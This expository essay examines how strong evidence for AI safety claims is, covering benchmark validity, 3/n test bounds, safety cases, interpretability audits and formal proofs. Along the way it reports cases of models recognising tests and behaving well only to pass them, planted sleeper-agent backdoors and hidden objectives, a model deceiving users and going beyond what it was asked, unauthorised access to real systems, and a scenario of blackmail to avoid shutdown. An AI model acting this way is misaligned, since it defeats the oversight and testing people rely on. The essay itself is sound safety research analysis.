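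Even a claim about one model may depend on unreported details. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's layout, such as its spacing or punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. Results can also depend on the model's version. Another 2023 study reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% within three months, but every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added numbers that were not prime and found that the earlier version nearly always answered "prime" and the later one nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version had been working out whether the numbers were prime, so the fall in accuracy was not a loss of ability.

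Other researchers cannot check such details if the model is no longer available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept access open for researchers. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B and repeat an experiment years later, but only the company that owns a closed model can keep it available.

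The prime-number test lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read papers from leading conferences on 445 language model benchmarks, looking for evidence of construct validity. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, 32.4% compared the models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

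The choice of questions can unintentionally bias a result. Bean and colleagues cite benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied partly on questions that were simply easy to obtain.

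GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, shows how to keep a claim within its evidence. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but people often cite it as a test of reasoning. Suppose a model correctly answers 1,213 of the 1,319 test questions, a share p of about 92%, and a newspaper reports that "language models can reason mathematically". With n questions, the standard error of the score is

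√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/1,319) ≈ 0.0075,

or about 0.75 percentage points. The usual margin of error is twice that, so a rival model with 91% may be no worse. A claim that the evidence supports would be: "The March version of this model, given each question once and told to show its working, correctly answered 92% (±1.5 points) of a set of English word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Some of the problems may have appeared in its training data."

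The last sentence matters because models have scored noticeably lower on new problems written to resemble GSM8K. To justify dropping it, the researcher would have to test the model on new problems. Separate tests of reading and arithmetic would help show how much of the score comes from reasoning. The researcher could make a claim about language models in general only after repeating these tests on models from several developers.

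## Safety claims about models that are only partly understood

A company that releases a model claims, at least implicitly, that the model is safe enough for people to use. This is harder to support with evidence than a claim about the model's score on school mathematics, because it concerns future uses, and harm may be rare or occur only in situations nobody thought to test.

### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries set out safety claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators after explosions on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator lists the hazards, argues that each is under control and gives the evidence, which makes it easier for a regulator to find the weakest step in the argument.

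Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital's main safety claim might be that the summaries will not cause doctors to prescribe drugs that patients are allergic to. This could depend on two smaller claims, that the model rarely leaves out an allergy and that doctors also check the allergy record. Each needs its own evidence, and the uncertainty accumulates. If a safety argument depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

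A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for 30 years.

### Four claims of different strength

People use the word "safe" for claims that need very different evidence.

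| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model did a harmful thing. | A reliable record of one case | How often it happens, and why |
| It did not do so in these tests. | The records of the tests | Everything outside the tests |
| It will not do so in use, or only below some rate. | Tests that resemble use, or another reason to expect the same results | What happens if the use changes |
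| It lacks the disposition to do so. | Evidence about how it would behave in situations nobody has tried | Accidents and honest mistakes |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives examples of the first claim. In three incidents during cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards off, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up had connected them to the internet. Records of what the models did are enough to establish that this happened. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, an explanation that needs more evidence than those records.

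A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model could have a disposition to deceive its users about its mistakes but never show it, because it never makes a mistake that matters. A model without this disposition can still make mistakes, such as recommending the wrong dose of a drug.

### What a clean set of tests supports

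Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

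p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If people then use the model a million times, the tests are compatible with up to about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

This may be good enough if the failure is a badly formatted summary, but a thousand missed allergies could kill people. Testers would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a million uses. Even at that rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in the million uses. Reducing this chance to 5% would require about 58 million clean trials.

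The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 300 situations, each worded ten ways, and the model always handles all ten wordings alike, there are only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%.

### When use differs from the tests

The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of future uses. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the tests left out, such as long tasks in which the model has access to a company's bank account. The 3,000 clean trials put no limit on the failure rate in those uses. If the model failed in all of them, and in one of every thousand other uses, the overall failure rate would be about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures in a million uses. Faults can also appear in behavior that a tester would not connect with their cause, as when training on insecure code made GPT-4o praise dictators.

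Some users deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and they share the ones that work. Developers also keep changing their models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of what interpretability research can contribute to safety, points out that if a model continues to learn after release, earlier test results describe a version that is no longer running.

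The bound also fails if the model can distinguish tests from use. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model could pass any number of trials set in 2023 and still insert weaknesses in 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well during that training, so few updates affected the mechanism responsible.

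The researchers had planted that behaviour, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

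### Finding a fault and proving there is none

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October and that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

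OpenAI could reach this decision without knowing why the model behaved this way or exactly how often it would do so in use. If the tests had found no such behavior, the result would have been much harder to interpret. Suppose a company will release a model only if it deceives people in fewer than one in a thousand tasks. If a model deceives people in 10 of 300 trials, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate in such trials is at least 1.8%, and it can stop testing. It would need about 3,000 trials with no deception to be equally confident that another model meets the standard.

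Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when a developer has made repeated attempts. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer tests 20 slightly different versions of it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A developer can reduce this problem by setting some tests aside and using them only once.

A failed safety test is imperfect evidence of how a model will behave outside testing. The model might recognise that the scenario is artificial and behave badly because it treats it as fiction. The failure shows that the model can behave this way, but testers still have to show that it would do so in use.

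### What internal evidence adds

A model may pass a test because it generally behaves well or because it has recognised the test. Its answers can be identical in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by examining the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Because the researchers knew very little else about what was happening inside the model, Smith et al. count this as a success for partial understanding. They say the main difficulty is making sure that the change is due to the model no longer recognising the test and is not a side effect of disturbing its activations. The 8% is not an upper limit, because the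 intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The description scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

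Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the tool in a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the tool still produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude recognised the test, though it never said so. The figure was 26% for problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

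The difference between tests and real conversations is a serious problem for applying the 3/n bound, because it suggests that the model can often tell the two apart. This doesn't show that the model behaves differently in use. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. It once reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

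Internal evidence can also show that a safety measure worked less well than it seems. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it forget dangerous information, then check that it does badly on an exam on the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the neurons of models trained this way to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low exam score therefore supports the claim that the model does not answer these questions in these tests, but it isn't enough to establish that the model can't answer them.

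### The blind audit

Researchers can plant a fault in a model to test whether internal evidence helps find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to identify the objective without telling them how the model had been trained.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors but held out a few. The model also exploited the held-out errors, so it had learned something more general than the specific errors it was trained to exploit.

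Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed.

This is good evidence that auditors can find a planted objective without knowing in advance what it is. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it. In a real model, the relevant documents might be extremely rare, or there might be none. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each team had the same chance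 of success, three successes would be compatible with any chance between about 19% and 99%.

Anthropic used the same kind of game to test its text descriptions, but without giving the auditor the training data. The auditor found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions helped a lot, but the auditor still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts.

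The value of an audit that finds nothing depends on how often such audits succeed when there is something to find. Let q be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and s the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a hidden objective after a clean audit is

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

Suppose the chance that a model has a fault before the audit, q, is 10%. A clean audit lowers that chance only to 8.6% if the probability of detecting the fault, s, is 15%, and to 2.7% if s is 75%. Nobody knows s for a real model, because researchers can measure detection rates only for faults they planted themselves.

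Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has reached a similar conclusion without a calculation. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but as saying that "failure to do so tells us little".

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Many researchers had hoped interpretability would eventually remove this asymmetry. If people understood everything a model computes, they could search it for harmful mechanisms and be confident they had missed none. But the two best-known teams pursuing full understanding have turned to more immediate goals.

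Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Smith and colleagues write that ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, both in their own work and elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors that show no sign of disappearing. The hydra effect, in which a model compensates for a part that researchers remove, makes experimental results harder to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, which adds steps an explanation has to cover.

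The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. It had predicted that classifiers built on the resulting features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now starts from a practical problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and tries the simplest method first. It still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

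One commenter on Smith's post disagreed with the change, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The first argument is a good reason for some researchers to continue with the larger project, but it does not help a company that has to decide next month whether to release a model.

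Anthropic's team gave similar reasons a year later but put more emphasis on urgency. Lindsey writes that the company has to investigate cases where its models did unwanted things, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

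Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". A safety case can still use evidence from such tools, as long as its conclusion does not depend on the tools catching every problem.

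### From an explanation to a guarantee

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda rejects an argument he once accepted, that interpretability is the only realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable. According to this argument, people have to look inside a deceptive system because it can output whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor". He agrees that behavioural tests have real weaknesses, but thinks the argument fails because it applies a lower standard to interpretability.

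Barez and colleagues show why an accurate explanation of a model can fail to guarantee its safety. They imagine auditors who examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. The review therefore recommends that auditors state how much they examined. They could report, for example, that they found no such circuit among the 10% of components that scored highest for influence on the output.

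Even careful explanations of tiny networks have needed revision. After researchers explained how networks do addition that wraps around, as on a clock, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account in 2023 of how networks learn a broader family of operations that includes it. Another team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic explanation is only the best account that current evidence supports.

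An explanation can leave out a great deal and still help us understand a system, as the ideal gas law does. A safety guarantee also has to cover what the explanation leaves out, because those details may cause a rare failure.

### Whether safety requires understanding

If neither tests nor explanations can guarantee that a model is safe, it may seem unfair to insist on understanding it, since people already rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century without a settled explanation of why it works.

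The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in 2019 to argue that doctors should judge medical AI by whether careful trials show that it is accurate and helps patients. He argued that demanding an explanation can do harm, because medical theories are often wrong and a plausible explanation can make a bad treatment look good. In the 1980s, for example, doctors knew that patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. In a large trial reported in 1989, 7.7% of patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

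Maya Krishnan argued more generally in 2020 that people who ask for an interpretable algorithm usually want something else, such as evidence that its answers are justified or that it does not discriminate. They can often get this more directly. For instance, a bank can compare an algorithm's error rates for different groups of applicants without knowing how it reached any decision.

These arguments are strong when people can run trials that resemble the intended use and can tolerate a few failures during them. A hospital could test its note-summarising model this way, and the trial would be better evidence of the model's safety than any circuit diagram available today.

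Safety claims based on testing or a track record are weaker where a single failure would be a disaster. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers also rely on knowing how the parts work, how each can fail, and whether one failure could cause another. This knowledge helps them predict what would happen in conditions that no aircraft has yet met, where a track record is of little help, as the Nimrod review showed.

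Some machines, unlike medicines, can also detect that they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers exposed this by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, without reading the software. So better tests may be enough even when a system responds to being tested, provided it can't distinguish them from ordinary use. Such tests are becoming difficult to design for language models, if Anthropic's descriptions of the models' activations are even roughly right.

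London could reply that people also behave differently when someone is watching, and society licenses drivers and surgeons anyway. But an examiner knows a great deal about people in general, including what usually motivates them, and has seen how earlier candidates turned out. We have less experience of this kind with language models, and it goes out of date with each new one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models quite well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent if future models will face situations that current ones have not, because a good track record may then not carry over from one model to the next.

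Much of the disagreement is therefore about particular uses. Krishnan's bank can measure its own errors, but a company that wants to rule out a rare and irreversible harm needs a reason to trust its model in untested situations. Partial understanding can give it that reason if it covers the mechanism that matters, as an engineer's knowledge of a fuel line does, and if someone has checked that it correctly predicts the model's behavior in new cases.

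### Formal guarantees

Some researchers want to prove mathematically that a system is safe. Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The two-neuron network that imitates squaring, f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1), gives a small example. Between 0 and 1 it outputs x, and x − x² is never more than 0.25. Between 1 and 2 it outputs 3x − 2, and 3x − 2 − x² is never more than 0.25 either. So for every number from 0 to 2,

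|f(x) − x²| ≤ 0.25.

The theorem makes it unnecessary to test the network on this range, but it required a precise statement of what the network should do, how much error is acceptable and which inputs it covers. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the range, and the network is wrong by 72 for an input of 10.

Computers can find such proofs for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Language models are much larger, and checking every input is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

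A shorter proof has to use some structure in the network, so understanding the network could help. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of how the networks worked, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. But small errors in parts of the network with no known structure added up, and Gross and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to using the method on larger models. The theory of training that Simon and colleagues hope for would not provide such proofs by itself, because it is meant to predict average behaviour accurately, not to prove limits on the worst case.

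Safety also depends on what a model's outputs do in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a safety guarantee should have three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification within that world model, or at least a bound on the probability of harm.

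Suppose an AI system controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model describes how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 3.9 millimoles per litre. The verifier must prove that this holds for every patient and every meal the world model allows. Link uncertainty arises here too. If the world model leaves out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar for hours, a patient who drinks may collapse even if the proof is flawless.

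For a general-purpose assistant, the specification may be even harder to write than the world model. Experts checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could read the short formal statement of the hypothesis and agree that it meant the right thing. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes advice harmless, and the same instructions for mixing chemicals may help both a teacher and a poisoner.

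Guarantees are more practical when they concern a single output. If a language model writes a program to sort lists, it can also write a proof that the program puts every possible list in order. As with the Riemann proof, the user then doesn't need to trust the model.
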